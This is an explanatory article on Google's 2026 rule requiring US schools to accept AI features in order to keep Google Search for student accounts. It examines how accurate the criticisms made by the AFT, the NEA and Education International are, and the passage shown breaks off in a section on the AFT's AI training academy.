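# US education unions against Google's rule that schools accept AI to keep Search

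## What happened in November 2026, and who are the parties?

On 3 November 2026 Google announced new terms for the accounts that American schools give their students. From 2027, Google Search and Gemini AI tools will be off for K-12 students (kindergarten to the end of high school, roughly ages 5 to 18) until their school turns them on. Google will not offer schools a version of Search without AI features, so a school that doesn't want its students to have those features must also give up Google Search on their accounts. The two largest US education unions, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) and the National Education Association (NEA), objected. On 20 November Education International, the global federation to which both belong, reported and widened their criticism. Its *Education unions condemn Google's attempt to force AI into schools* (2026) contains the two central charges in the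 dispute: that Google's move undermines democratic decision-making in education, and that it places corporate interests ahead of students' rights and needs.

Under Google's rule, schools that keep Search must accept the AI features inside it, but they can turn off the Gemini chatbot. Google had clarified this by 8 November, the local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported in *Google clarifies school AI policy, but dispute over student searches remains* (2026). The earliest news reports made the rule sound broader. On the day of the announcement, Ortutay (2026) wrote for the Associated Press, in *Google will cut off search access for students*, that students would lose the search engine unless their school system "also opts in to artificial intelligence tools", which readers could easily take to include the chatbot. The change has not yet taken effect. McNeal (2026), in *Google is making it harder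 for schools to say no to AI*, reported that it would happen in 2027.

### The unions

The NEA is the largest union in the United States, with about three million members. Most work in public schools, as teachers or as support staff such as classroom aides and bus drivers. Others teach in colleges, have retired, or are still training to teach. The AFT, whose president is Randi Weingarten, has about 1.8 million members, including many nurses and government employees. Wilkins, in *Think of the Children*, describes it as the country's second-largest teachers' union. The two totals overlap because the unions have merged their branches in several states and cities. The teachers' union in Los Angeles belongs to both, and New York City's is the AFT's largest local branch. New York City and Los Angeles have the country's two biggest school systems, and both had restricted students' use of AI before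 Google's announcement.

Both unions lobby legislatures, campaign in elections, and bargain over pay and working conditions through their local branches. Neither has a vote on whether a school buys software from Google. Their objection is a public argument addressed to Google and the people who make that decision.

Education International was formed in 1993, when the separate international bodies that the AFT and the NEA belonged to merged. It represents over 33 million education employees in 375 organisations across 180 countries and territories, according to *Teaching, AI, and the Human Core of Education* (Doucet, 2026), a paper it published itself. It publishes research, lobbies international bodies and publicises its members' disputes, as it did here, but it does not bargain with American employers. Its article of 20 November supported two of its own members, so it is not a third, independent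 verdict on Google. The article also added the federation's own worries about schools' dependence on a few technology companies.

### Google's place in American schools

Most public schools in the US belong to a school district, a local public body that runs the schools in an area, usually under an elected board. Districts that use Google's software take a package named Google Workspace for Education, which includes Docs, Drive, Gmail and Classroom, where teachers set and collect work. The district creates a Google account for each student, and an administrator employed by the district or school decides which services the student can use with it. The November rule applies only to these managed student accounts, not to personal accounts that students open themselves.

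The administrator uses a control panel that Google calls the Admin console. A setting there can apply to the whole district or to one group of accounts, so a district can allow a service in its high schools and block it for younger children. Much in this dispute depends on Google's default settings, which apply until an administrator changes them. Students can use a service that is "on by default" unless the administrator turns it off. If a service is "off by default", the administrator must turn it on before students can use it.

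Google is "by far the dominant provider of education technology for U.S. schools", in Ortutay's words, and says that 150 million students and teachers use Classroom worldwide. Many of those students work on Chromebooks, low-cost laptops that run Google's operating system. The most common figure for their US reach, about 80% of classrooms, comes from a complaint that parents filed against Google in December, which ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026) summarised. That figure deserves some care because it comes from people suing Google. The same complaint also attributes the 150 million to students alone, while Google's count includes teachers. But nobody in the dispute, including Google, has suggested it is a minor supplier.

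Google's main spokesman is Chris Phillips, the vice president who runs its education business. He announced the new defaults in *Designing responsible AI for learning* (Phillips, 2026). He also announced that Guided Learning, an AI setting meant to lead students through a problem step by step without giving the answer, was coming to Search and Classroom. Google said it had surveyed administrators and teachers and wanted schools to control students' access to AI, according to CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* (2026).

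Much of the confusion in early November came from several Google products that share a name or sit inside one another. Gemini is both Google's family of AI models and the chatbot that runs on them. Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, answers questions and makes study guides from documents the user supplies. Gemini in Classroom is a tab inside Classroom where students can use the chatbot and Gemini Notebook for their coursework.

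Switching off the Gemini chatbot does not remove the two AI features in Google Search, AI Overviews and AI Mode. AI Overviews are AI-written summaries that Google places above the ordinary list of results. AI Mode lets users converse with an AI instead of reading links. *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026) describes it as a "chatbot-like tool". Even when administrators turned off the older switch for Search, users could still see AI Overviews, much as signed-out users would, according to Google's help page *Turn Search and Assistant on or off for users*.

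### How Gemini came to be on by default

Google first offered Gemini to teenagers at school in June 2024, when it let administrators enable the chatbot, as THE Journal's *Google Brings Gemini AI to Teens in the Classroom* (2024) reported. Teenagers with personal accounts had been able to use it since November 2023, but Google held it back from school accounts while it gathered opinions from educators and built more controls. The service was free to schools. It was off by default so that administrators could decide if and when to activate it, according to Data Phoenix's *Google is enabling Gemini access to teens*.

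A year later Google planned the reverse. *Google Workspace for K-12*, a guide from LHRIC, a regional technology centre that serves schools in New York State, warned that Google would turn on Gemini and NotebookLM for existing customers unless they opted out by 1 August 2025. The setting would apply at the top level of a district's accounts, and groups lower down normally inherit it. Google did not carry this through at the time, according to *What to know about Google turning on Gemini for schools* by Robbie Torney, who heads AI assessments at an institute of Common Sense Media. That nonprofit reviews technology for children and has been among Google's sharper critics on this subject. Google did, however, include its Gemini tools in the standard education package at no extra cost, as PhoneArena's *Google's latest AI rollout targets students and teachers in surprising ways* noted, so districts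 had no added price to consider.

The lasting change came in 2026, through Classroom. In the spring, the Gemini tab was still limited to users aged 18 and over, and was on for them by default, according to an earlier version of Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*. Google announced in June that students of all ages would get it. On 4 August Google (2026) published the details for administrators, and the tab began to appear on the web on 10 August and on mobile devices a week later. Students can use it to turn class materials into flashcards or a practice quiz. They can also pick an assignment and have Gemini take its title, instructions and course materials into account.

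"On by default for all ages" is accurate only for the Gemini in Classroom switch. According to the current version of Google's *Manage access to Gemini in Classroom*, the tab appears only if the account has the role of student, that switch is on, and the district has also turned on the Gemini chatbot or Gemini Notebook. Where an administrator had earlier switched off Gemini in Classroom for students, it remained off. In August, Google therefore added Gemini to Classroom for students only in districts that already allowed one of these tools, but it did not ask those districts again. Ortutay's report that Google allowed Gemini only for students of 18 or older until August fits the Classroom tab but not the chatbot, which schools had been able to give to teenagers since 2024.

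Even on that narrower account, schools have a real grievance. A district might have allowed the chatbot for one supervised course without ever considering it as a permanent part of Classroom. Torney wrote that several administrators told the *New York Times*, which reported the change on 14 August, that they had learned of it only afterwards. He complained that the approach "defaults to adoption, rather than permission". *Schools Caught Flat-Footed After Google Makes Gemini Chatbot Available to All Students* (Jiang, 2026) describes a high-school principal in Plymouth, Ohio, who heard about the change from a news story. Ohio had just begun to require every district to have an AI policy. Justin Reich, who studies education technology at MIT, told Jiang that schools normally set aside time to weigh a new feature before students get it. This time they had to decide almost immediately whether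 to prohibit it. The head of Securly, which provides online-safety services to schools, compared the administrators' task to "whack-a-mole" because Gemini appears on several platforms at once.

Google replied that it had announced the plan in June and that administrators could turn Gemini off at any time. Both points are true, but June to early August is mostly summer holiday in American schools, and the detailed notice came six days before the rollout. Google's competitors were more cautious. Microsoft's Copilot chatbot is off by default in school accounts, and administrators can turn it on only for students aged 13 or older. Anthropic bars minors from using its chatbot. Jiang reported that Gemini was the only AI chatbot open to K-12 students of every age.

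The November announcement gave these critics most of what they had wanted on Gemini tools, which will now stay off until a school asks for them. The unions would have had little to object to if Google had stopped there. But Google applied the same default to Search, which schools had long treated as a basic utility, and declined to separate Search from its AI.

### Timeline, June to December 2026

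- June: Google announces that students of all ages will get Gemini in Classroom.
- 10 August: The Gemini tab begins to appear in Classroom for students under 18 whose districts already allow the underlying tools.
- 14 August: The *New York Times* reports the change, and an outcry follows.
- September: New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest districts, announce one-year moratoriums on students' use of generative AI, according to ABC News.
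- 3 November: Google announces that Search and the Gemini tools will be off for K-12 accounts until administrators turn them on. New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, is among the critics whom CBS News reports the same day.
- 8 November: Fingerlakes1.com reports Google's clarification that schools can refuse the chatbot and keep Search, AI features included.
- 11 November: Students, teachers and parents protest near a Google office in Chicago, as a photograph in Associated Press' *Google Faces Lawsuit From Parents Over AI in Schools* (2026) records.
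- 13 November: Kelly Gonez, a member of the Los Angeles school board, accuses Google of trying to "hold school districts hostage", in a meeting covered by Merod (2026), in *How are schools responding to Google's AI Search controversy?*
- 19 November: The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises staff at Google and its parent company, has objected to the bundling of AI with Search, reports Washenko (2026), in *Employees call out Google over AI Search in schools*.
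- 20 November: Education International publishes its article on the AFT's and the NEA's criticism.
- 27 November: Los Angeles has blocked AI features in Google Search without a formal announcement, according to PBS News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access* (2026).
- 1 December: Parents from eight states bring a class action against Google in a federal court in Texas, which their lawyers announce in Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026).
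- 1 December: Democratic members of Congress want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Google, according to Common Dreams' *Dems Call for DOJ Probe of Google Effort* (2026).

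## What does Google's rule change for a school?

The announcement of 3 November covers four products: Google Search, the Gemini chatbot, Gemini Notebook and Gemini in Classroom. Students will have no access to any of them until their school's administrators "explicitly turn them on", according to the announcement as quoted in Schwartz (2026), *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*.

By putting Search on this list, Google has in effect classed its search engine as an AI product. The other three exist to give students AI, so a school that doesn't want AI gives up little by keeping them turned off. But students also use Search to find a museum's website or check a date, as they did for more than two decades before it had AI summaries.

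That helps to explain why some early reports wrongly treated the loss of Search as a consequence of refusing Gemini. A school loses Search if its administrator leaves Search off, whatever the school decides about Gemini.

### What an administrator can switch

A default matters most in districts that don't change their settings. Students there now have Google Search with AI Overviews. Once the new rule takes effect, they will lose Google Search unless the district acts.

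The high school in Plymouth, Ohio, whose principal learned of the August rollout from the news, keeps Gemini off because its teachers as a whole have had no training in it, Education Week (2026) reported. In August, a school like this had to make sure Gemini was off. From 2027, it can ignore Gemini, but somebody will have to remember to turn on Search.

The effect on districts that have already approved Gemini is less clear. In August, Google treated their earlier approval as enough to add the new tab in Classroom. The November sentence, read literally, means that they must approve each product again, because access will be off for every K-12 account until they do. Google has promised to "share more specifics with schools in the coming months".

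The products have separate controls. A district could keep the general chatbot off but allow Gemini Notebook, which lets students ask questions about documents their teacher has picked. However, the Gemini in Classroom tab currently requires one of those two to be on.

Schools have much less choice within Search. Jiang (2026), in *Google's New Rules Hand Schools Hard Choices About AI and Search*, describes the plan as an "on/off" switch for AI. That is roughly accurate for Search, because schools can only turn the ordinary list of links and the AI features on or off together.

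Ross (2026) explains in *How Will Google's New AI Search Policy Affect Schools?*, a guide for educators, that students will keep Classroom, Docs, Sheets and Drive even if their district turns on none of the four products. They will still be able to write and submit essays with Google's software, but they won't be able to use Google Search for research.

It is less clear whether the change covers AI features inside those other programs. McNeal points out that Google has built AI into many of its products, including a writing aid named "Help me write". The list of four does not mention such features, but Ross takes the new default to cover "related generative features" too.

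### The two forms of Search

A district that turns Search on will reportedly choose between two versions. Ross describes one with AI Overviews and open-ended AI chat, and another that replaces the open-ended chat with Guided Learning. Ross attributes this to "numerous reports" and advises schools to confirm the options before making plans. That is sensible, because the passages Schwartz quotes from Google's post mention Guided Learning in Search but not a choice between versions.

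The version with open chat is roughly what students have now. Each AI Overview has a way into AI Mode at the bottom, according to Common Sense Media's *Google Search*, so a student who asks a follow-up question starts a conversation with an AI. AI Mode also has its own tab next to "News" and "Images", and it keeps track of earlier questions in the conversation, as PBS News explained in July. Google gives every user under 18 the same Search, so a seven-year-old gets the same AI features as a seventeen-year-old.

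Guided Learning, which Google introduced in the Gemini chatbot in August 2025, starts in Search when Google's software guesses that a student wants "certain types of homework help". Search then takes the student through the topic or problem step by step. Google says, for example, that a student who pastes in a complex physics problem or asks for help writing a book report would see prompts to think about the concepts instead of going directly to an answer.

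The software has to guess which searches are homework, because students don't label them and a question about volcanoes could come from a worksheet or from curiosity. If it misses a homework question, the student presumably gets whatever Search would otherwise show. Neither Google's description nor Ross's makes clear whether that would include a normal AI Overview with the answer in it, which would matter to a district that chose this version to keep ready-made answers away from students.

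Guided Learning is still generative AI. However well it works as a teaching tool, a district that forbids generative AI cannot use it without breaking its own policy.

Google planned to begin a pilot in selected US schools later in November, gather educators' opinions, and then expand to other districts over the following months. *Google rolls out Guided Learning AI tool to schools worldwide* (Rojas, 2026) reported that Google was already releasing the Classroom version around the world to schools that had Gemini turned on. Google has tested the tool with school students in Sierra Leone, but inside Gemini rather than Search. Many administrators may therefore have to choose a version of Search when other schools have used the guided one for only a few months.

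### What "off" meant under the earlier setting

Administrators can already turn off Search, which the Admin console lists as part of a service called "Search and Assistant", but students can still search without it. When the service is on, students search as signed-in users and can get personal results. When it is off, according to Google's help page, they can still search the web, get AI Overviews and use Lens, which searches with a picture instead of words. Google just doesn't draw on information from the student's account or save information to it.

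So the old switch controls whether a student's searches are linked to the student's account. It could never remove the search engine or the AI. An administrator can also enforce SafeSearch, but that only filters explicit content.

The Next Web reported that administrators who wanted to remove the AI had to block Google.com entirely, because Google provided no switch that would disable the AI and leave Search working. Amanda Bickerstaff of the organisation AI for Education explained why that option was unattractive: "What are you going to say? That kids can't search the web?" Parents had the same difficulty at home. eWeek's *Google Disputes Child-Safety Report on AI Search as Control Gap Persists* reported that none of Google's documented controls for a child's account would turn off AI Overviews or AI Mode and keep the standard results.

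Some schools had found a partial way around this. Amanda Kordeliski, the president of the American Association of School Librarians, told K-12 Dive in August that many of her colleagues had removed students' ability to chat with Google's AI summaries on school devices. She based this on meetings with colleagues around the country, so it can't be used to estimate how many districts had done it. Her account suggests that the chat was easier to remove than the summaries. It is unclear whether those schools could keep this arrangement under the new controls, since both versions of Search that Ross describes involve some exchange with an AI.

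Under the new setting, turning Google Search off makes it unavailable, which helps schools that want to withdraw it without blocking a web address. But the change also seems to remove a useful middle option. Under the old setting, a district worried about privacy could let students look things up without Google saving the searches to their accounts. Unless Google preserves that option, the district will have to choose between signed-in Search and no Google Search.

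### Google's reasons

Google presents the new default as a response to people in education who wanted more control. Phillips wrote that the company had listened to "schools, teachers, leading researchers, and policymakers", and that it wanted school leaders to use AI "as they see fit". This is easy to believe after the outcry in August. Even some determined critics liked the idea at first. Jodi Carreon, a mother in Southern California who runs the campaign group Schools Beyond Screens, was excited when she read that schools could turn off AI features, according to NPR's *Why is Google cutting off Search from AI-free schools?* (2026).

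Those requests explain much less about Search. The complaint in August was about a chatbot that had appeared in Classroom without schools' agreement. In the passages that Schwartz quotes, Google names nobody who had asked it to turn off the search engine. Phillips gave the *New York Times* a technical reason for that part of the rule, in an extract quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Turn Off Search For Schools That Reject AI* (2026): "Search and A.I. are deeply integrated." This explains why Google prefers one product with everything in it but, as Ross points out, it doesn't establish that Google couldn't offer a version without generative AI.

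Google's new controls don't let a district keep ordinary search results without AI, and no Google setting allowed that before November either. Administrators do gain a switch that actually turns Search off, and they may gain a guided version of Search. Google can point to these added settings as progress toward its stated goal, in another passage that Schwartz quotes, of giving school leaders "control and confidence" in using AI.

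Some critics suspect a different motive. Rogelberg (2026), in *Schools blocking AI from student computers will now lose access*, quotes a critic of education technology who thought Google was trying to "force people to use AI" and saw no educational reason for it. Merod reported that Kelly Gonez, the Los Angeles board member, told her colleagues that "the timing is not coincidental", because the country's two largest districts had just restricted AI. The timing fits her suspicion, but it fits Google's account equally well, since the company also faced a backlash over Gemini in those weeks and had strong reason to respond. Ross judges the rule by the pressure it puts on schools, whatever Google intended, which seems the better approach.

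### When the change will happen

Google promises in its post to give details in the months before the change, but the passages Schwartz quotes include no date. Rojas noted that the usual estimate of early 2027 comes from what Google told the *New York Times*. LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools* (2026) gives the month as January.

January is the middle of the American school year, when teachers have already planned lessons around the tools they have. A district that wanted to ask its elected board whether to accept AI, or to try another search engine first, would have very little time.

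### An example: a district that bans student AI

Suppose a district forbids all its students to use generative AI. It gives each of them a Chromebook and a managed Google account, and it has turned off Gemini and Gemini Notebook, so no Gemini tab appears in Classroom. A thirteen-year-old writing an essay on the causes of the First World War types a question on the topic into Google. What the student sees depends on how the district has set up Search.

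| Period | What the district does | What the student sees |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | Leaves the Search service on | Signed-in results, with AI Overviews and a route into AI Mode |
| Before the change | Turns the Search service off | Results much like a signed-out user's, still with AI Overviews |
| Before the change | Blocks Google.com | No Google Search |
| Before the change | Uses outside software to block AI Overviews | Search results without the AI summaries, if the software works |
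| After the change | Leaves Search off | A message that Search is not available |
| After the change | Turns on Search with open chat | Results with AI Overviews and open-ended AI chat |
| After the change | Turns on Search with Guided Learning | Step-by-step prompts when the software detects certain homework questions |

Before the change, Google's settings do not let this district enforce its ban and keep Search. The student may see an AI summary about the war whether the Search service is on or off. The district can tolerate that, perhaps because the student asked only for search results, or it can find another way to block the summaries. Los Angeles has used a third-party app to block AI Overviews since its restrictions began in September, according to Merod. The Los Angeles district has half a million students, and the move surprised students and parents, a local campaigner said in PBS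 News' *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI* (2026).

After the change, the district can keep to its policy by doing nothing. The student can't search with Google but can still write the essay in Docs, submit it through Classroom, and do the research on another search engine if the district permits one. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, wants schools to take this approach. He told Ortutay that they should help students find alternatives that protect privacy better and teach them to do research that goes beyond "search and click".

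Students will see what Phillips described as "a message from their school" saying that Search is unavailable. Although Google wrote the terms, parents who want to know why their child can't use Google will probably call the school first.

The district's other option is to turn Search on, and this is where the new default makes the biggest difference. The student might see the same AI summary as in 2026, but back then the district could regard it as something Google had added to a service it already used. After the change, an administrator will have turned Search on knowing that it came with AI and that the district's policy forbids AI. If the district chooses the guided version, the student may get questions about the alliances of 1914 instead of a finished explanation, but the district will still have allowed an AI to ask them. The district could also turn Search on and keep using outside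 software to remove the AI, as Los Angeles reportedly does, but it would then rely on that software to keep up with Google's changes.

The restrictions in New York and Los Angeles apply only to elementary and middle schools, according to Ortutay. A district with a ban like this could turn Search on for its high schools and leave it off for younger students, if administrators can set the new Search switch separately for each group of accounts, as they can with the existing one.

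In every version of the example, the rule applies only to the account that the school provides. The same thirteen-year-old can use Google Search with all its AI features at home, on a phone with a personal account.

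## What did the unions say, and is it accurate?

The unions' statements are short. The AFT responded on the day of Google's announcement and later started a petition. The NEA stated a general principle, and Education International quoted both unions and added a broader argument. Their objections differ somewhat, and parts of their statements describe the rule much more accurately than others.

### The AFT

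By the evening of 3 November, Randi Weingarten had publicly accused Google of putting its commercial interests ahead of children's education, according to TecStudio's *Google enfrenta críticas de sindicato e entidade ao atrelar IA ao Search* (2026), a report on a Brazilian technology site that credits the English-language site Wccftech. In an article that Education International published in English on 20 November, her union, the AFT, calls it "unfortunate" that Google has "prioritized its business interests over the education of our children". Education International gives no date for these words, but they match the Brazilian report so closely that both probably go back to one statement made on 3 November.

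The AFT also complained that Google "bans access to its tools altogether" instead of working with educators and parents on privacy and safety. According to Education International, the union objected to an "all-or-nothing" choice while serious questions remain about whether AI tools are safe, transparent and useful for teaching. The union wants Google to talk to educators and families and adopt stronger safeguards for privacy and data protection.

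Those safeguards wouldn't solve the problem, because Google could stop storing students' searches and still refuse to offer Search without AI. The passages that Education International quotes contain no request for a version of Search without AI, though the AFT may have meant its request as a first step.

Google said it had surveyed administrators and teachers, so it would dispute the suggestion that it ignored educators. The AFT's criticism about parents has better support. When Phillips listed the people Google had listened to, he named schools, teachers, researchers and policymakers, but not parents.

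The AFT was blunter in its petition, *Tell Google to stop forcing AI into classrooms*, which is undated, though the file name of its picture suggests 19 November. It calls the rule "a false choice and a shameful abuse of Big Tech's power" and cites Common Sense Media on the harms of Google's AI. "Unfortunate" had been a mild word for early November, when Senator Bernie Sanders was calling the rule "extortion" (Eng, 2026, *Chicago parents protest Google's AI school policy*). Weingarten had already called for limits on AI in schools in a May speech, which the union publicised in *‘Devices Down, Eyes Up, Hands-On’*.

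The phrase "false choice" is better read here as a complaint that Google could create an AI-free Search for schools and has decided not to. Google hasn't shown that it couldn't. The phrase normally means that someone presents two options and hides a third, but Google isn't hiding an AI-free Search, because it doesn't have one to offer schools.

### The NEA

Education International also quotes the NEA as saying that "schools should never be forced to use AI," but doesn't say when or where the union made the statement. The NEA wants educators, school districts and parents to be free to choose AI tools for their students. It also wants them to have "the time and opportunity" to make sure the tools are useful, safe, fair and accessible, protect students' privacy, and keep educators involved.

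This passage doesn't mention Google or Search, and the NEA could have written it about any supplier. Because it doesn't describe Google's rule, it is hard to call inaccurate. It is also more favorable to AI than the AFT's petition, since the NEA wants districts to decide "which AI tools are right for their students" and presumably expects some districts to adopt some.

Google says it holds almost the same principle. "We believe schools should have control over AI in their classrooms," Phillips wrote in a passage quoted by Ortutay. Google and the NEA differ over what counts as control. Google offers schools a switch for each product. The NEA wants people in education to choose the AI tools themselves, but they can't decide separately on an AI feature that comes with Search and can't be removed.

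The new default gives schools some of the time that the NEA asks for. Gemini will stay off for as long as a district wants to evaluate it. But to evaluate AI Overviews before students see them, a district will have to keep Google Search turned off for student accounts.

### Education International

Education International describes Google's "reported decision to require schools to adopt its AI tools" if they want to keep using its "search and education services". According to Education International's summary, the American unions warn that this "undermines democratic decision-making in education" and puts the company's interests before students' rights and needs.

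The charge about democracy is Education International's own wording. The passages it quotes from the AFT and the NEA do not contain the word "democratic". The NEA comes closest to the idea because it includes school districts among those who should decide, and most districts answer to elected boards. But it also includes educators and parents, who are not elected, and its statement would make just as much sense for a private school. Both unions may well agree with the charge, but it would be a mistake to quote it as their words.

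The charge about corporate interests has a clearer basis in the AFT's statement, but Education International changed the wording. The AFT contrasted Google's business interests with "the education of our children". Neither union mentions students' "rights" in the quoted passages, although both mention privacy.

Education International also raises a concern that neither union raises in those passages: vendor lock-in, or dependence on a supplier that is costly to leave. It warns that public education must not become a "captive market". Its reasoning seems to be that a school that can't afford to leave a supplier can't really refuse what the supplier adds, however carefully the school assesses it. Education International wants "pedagogical needs and democratic governance" to guide the adoption of AI, with teachers and support staff helping to judge whether a tool works.

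This argument depends much less on the details of Google's rule than the others do. If Google offered schools an AI-free Search, that would resolve the AFT's main complaint, but schools would still depend on Google just as much.

### Do schools lose "education services"?

Schools that refuse AI lose only Search. Ross explains that they will keep Classroom and Docs. "Search and education services" might be a loose way of saying that Search is one of the services schools use, but that reading is difficult to accept because Education International also writes that schools have to choose between AI and Google's "search and education ecosystem".

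The AFT's phrase "bans access to its tools altogether" is wrong for the same reason, and also because an administrator can turn on Search and Gemini. The AFT makes a smaller error in its petition, where it writes that schools refusing AI will lose Search "for their students and educators". Google announced the change only for K-12 student accounts.

These mistakes make the rule sound much harsher than it is. If a district had to give up Classroom and Docs, it would need to move its assignments and students' files to another company's software and retrain its teachers, whereas a district that gives up Google Search only needs another way for students to search the web.

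The AFT has a decent excuse for its first statement, because the news reports on 3 November were also broad. Two days later, Ortutay (2026) explained in *Google will block search access for schools that ban AI use* that schools could turn each tool on or off separately. But this later version also included the claim that turning off all AI "is not possible if schools want to use Google products", which is hard to reconcile with what Ross says about Classroom and Docs. Education International could have been more careful, because it published its article on 20 November, well over a week after the press had reported that schools could refuse the chatbot.

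### Must schools accept the Gemini chatbot?

The phrase "adopt its AI tools" is too broad, because schools can keep Search and refuse the Gemini chatbot. But in its petition, the AFT says schools must "allow its artificial intelligence into classrooms" or lose Search. That wording is accurate, because an AI Overview on a student's screen is AI in the classroom even if the district has turned Gemini off.

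It is less clear whether this was always Google's plan. Eng wrote that Google "partially backtracked" after the backlash and dropped the demand about Gemini. If so, the AFT's claim about the chatbot was right on 3 November and became outdated when Google changed the rule. But TecStudio reported that same evening that administrators would turn on each service individually, and the sentence Ortutay quoted from Google that day is also consistent with separate switches. Google probably clarified a rule that people had misread, though the misreading came from Google's own announcement.

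### Is a service that is off by default "forced" on anyone?

Nobody is literally forcing schools to use AI. If an administrator does nothing, students will have none of the four products, so the November default puts less pressure on schools that don't want the chatbot than the August rollout did.

But people also say someone is forced when refusing would do them too much harm. An employee who must accept unpaid overtime or lose the job is free to leave, but most people would still call that pressure. If the unions mean "forced" in this sense, the word is fair only if refusing leaves a school badly off compared with some earlier situation, so the answer depends heavily on which earlier situation we choose.

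Students at a school that refuses AI will soon lose Google Search, which they could use in 2026. But Search already included AI in 2026, and districts that objected to it had much the same choices then as they will have after the change. Compared with 2026, "forced" is therefore a strong word for a rule that mostly changes the default.

The complaint seems stronger if Search today is compared with Search before AI Overviews. Schools got used to a search engine that gave students a list of links. Google then added generative AI, and schools must now accept it to keep Search. The unions probably have this comparison in mind, and it seems reasonable because the schools didn't ask for the change.

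The pressure on schools to accept AI depends on how easily they can replace Google Search. If an administrator can set up a good substitute in an afternoon, "forced" is an exaggeration.

The word fits students better than it fits schools. Once a district turns on Search, students who type in a question get whatever AI summary Google shows, without being asked. Students often have to use things they didn't choose, but normally a teacher or the district has chosen those things deliberately, and a district that turns on Search for the links hasn't chosen the summaries.

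### The protests of 11 November

Critics of the rule took their complaint to Google's offices eight days after the announcement. In Chicago, they planned to gather in a park at 3 p.m. and hold a press conference outside Google's office at 4 p.m., according to Action Network's *No to Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools*, the online call for the event.

Teachers took part, but no teachers' union seems to have organised the protest. Eng connects it with Illinois Families for Public Schools, a parents' group, and the call names no union. Four Norms' *No Big Tech Bullies in Our Schools Protest, November 11*, which advertised the rallies nationally, described them as parents rallying at Google offices. CBS News' *Protest against AI in schools, search block planned outside Google's Chicago office* said parents, students and teachers were expected, and its summary mentions no union. Members of the Chicago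 Teachers Union, the AFT's local branch, may well have come on their own.

The Chicago organisers made the argument about democracy more plainly than either national union. In the call, they asked why technology companies should have more say over public schools than "educators, families and school boards". At least 11 people who had just won seats on the city's school board had signed a pledge to support a three-year moratorium on generative AI, Eng reported. Karen Zaccor, a re-elected member, was working with parents' groups on a resolution about AI, screen time and privacy. Earlier in the year, the district had dropped a plan to use Gemini in high schools. Its officials hadn't yet decided how to respond to Google's rule.

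The Action Network call to protest also listed grievances about classroom apps that share students' data with AI companies, software that replaces teachers and counsellors, and pollution from data centres. Someone might have joined the protest for any of these reasons without caring much about the terms of Search.

*Google employees protest AI in schools policy* (Carrillo and Schmitz, 2026) reports protests in six cities. *New Yorkers protest Google's "A.i." policies for schools* (Pak, 2026) reports that about 50 people attended the one in New York, a small turnout for the country's largest school system. The groups there included Class Struggle Education Workers, which is an activist group, not the union that bargains for the city's teachers.

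Google did not answer Eng's questions about the protest or why it won't offer schools a version of Search without AI. It referred her to Phillips's announcement, which she found did not address the matter.

### Google's own employees

The Alphabet Workers Union, which objected on 19 November, usually deals with issues that affect its own members more directly. In July, its members delivered a petition signed by 4,500 employees for protection against layoffs, according to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026).

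Washenko summarised the union's worry about schools as Google requiring its AI tools to be "bundled" with Search. "Bundled", meaning offered only together, describes the rule more exactly than "forcing" does if the AI tools in question are the ones inside Search.

Carrillo and Schmitz reported that by 21 November, more than 550 Google employees had signed a petition for schools to have Search without AI, a change that would settle most of this dispute. That is a small part of Google's workforce, and about an eighth of the number who signed the petition on layoffs. The signatories may not work on Search, so the petition isn't evidence that Google could easily separate Search from AI.

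### Fairplay, parents and teachers

Josh Golin of Fairplay accused Google of trying to "strong-arm schools into using its AI products" and predicted this would backfire. He told Ortutay that Google's technology is in schools to develop "lifetime brand loyalty", not for learning. In that statement, he offered no evidence of Google's intentions, although a company does gain if children grow up using its products.

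Golin goes further than the unions. He thinks AI is unsafe for children and wants every school to turn off Google's AI tools as soon as possible, whereas the NEA would let each community decide. His advice somewhat weakens his accusation that Google is strong-arming schools, because if they can give up Google Search as readily as he suggests, Google has little leverage over them. He could reply that trying to coerce schools is wrong even if it fails.

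The parents who sued Google on 1 December are asking the court to make it disable AI features across its education products, according to Tech Justice Law. This goes further than asking for a separate Search, and would also take the tools away from districts that want them. *‘America’s youth are now nothing more than a business opportunity’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the parents accuse Google of forcing students to use AI. The word "forced", which had already appeared in the unions' statements and the protests, is now part of a legal dispute.

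Parents and teachers who spoke to the *Guardian* were more divided. Slashdot's *Parents and Teachers Decry Google Pledge To Yank Search* (2026) reproduces a long extract from the newspaper's 9 November report. Jen Atay, a teacher in Hawaii, thought it inappropriate for Google to test or develop AI with minors. A father in Virginia who uses AI at work said it helps him only because he has more than a decade of experience, which his two sons lack. A retired mother in Maryland said schools should switch to DuckDuckGo or another search engine.

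The extract can't show how common each view is, but it does show that the early misunderstanding had spread. A Californian called it "crazy" to remove Search "instead of just removing Gemini", although the rule allows exactly that. The same person wanted schools to permit Gemini so that students could learn not to trust everything an AI tells them.

A teacher of emerging technology in Texas sided with Google, saying "I do not blame Google" after a frustrating year of trying to teach students about AI with AI blocked. The NEA's principle that educators, school districts and parents should be free to decide wouldn't settle this teacher's problem, because the teacher wants AI that somebody else has decided to block.

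## Where do these unions stand on AI in schools?

Before November, none of the three organisations had asked for a complete ban on AI in schools. The AFT wanted no AI for elementary students and strict rules for older ones. The NEA accepted AI on conditions, and Education International worried most about who would control it. Their objections to Google's rule fit these positions fairly well. But three of Google's competitors pay for the academy where the AFT trains teachers in AI, and some of the union's branches had objected to this funding a year earlier.

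### The AFT's academy

The AFT first worked with AI companies. Microsoft became a partner in December 2023 through an agreement with the AFL-CIO, the union federation the AFT belongs to. On 8 July 2025, the AFT and its New York City branch, the United Federation of Teachers (UFT), launched the National Academy for AI Instruction, which offers the union's members free AI training. K-12 Dive reported that the academy aims to train more than 400,000 teachers by 2030.

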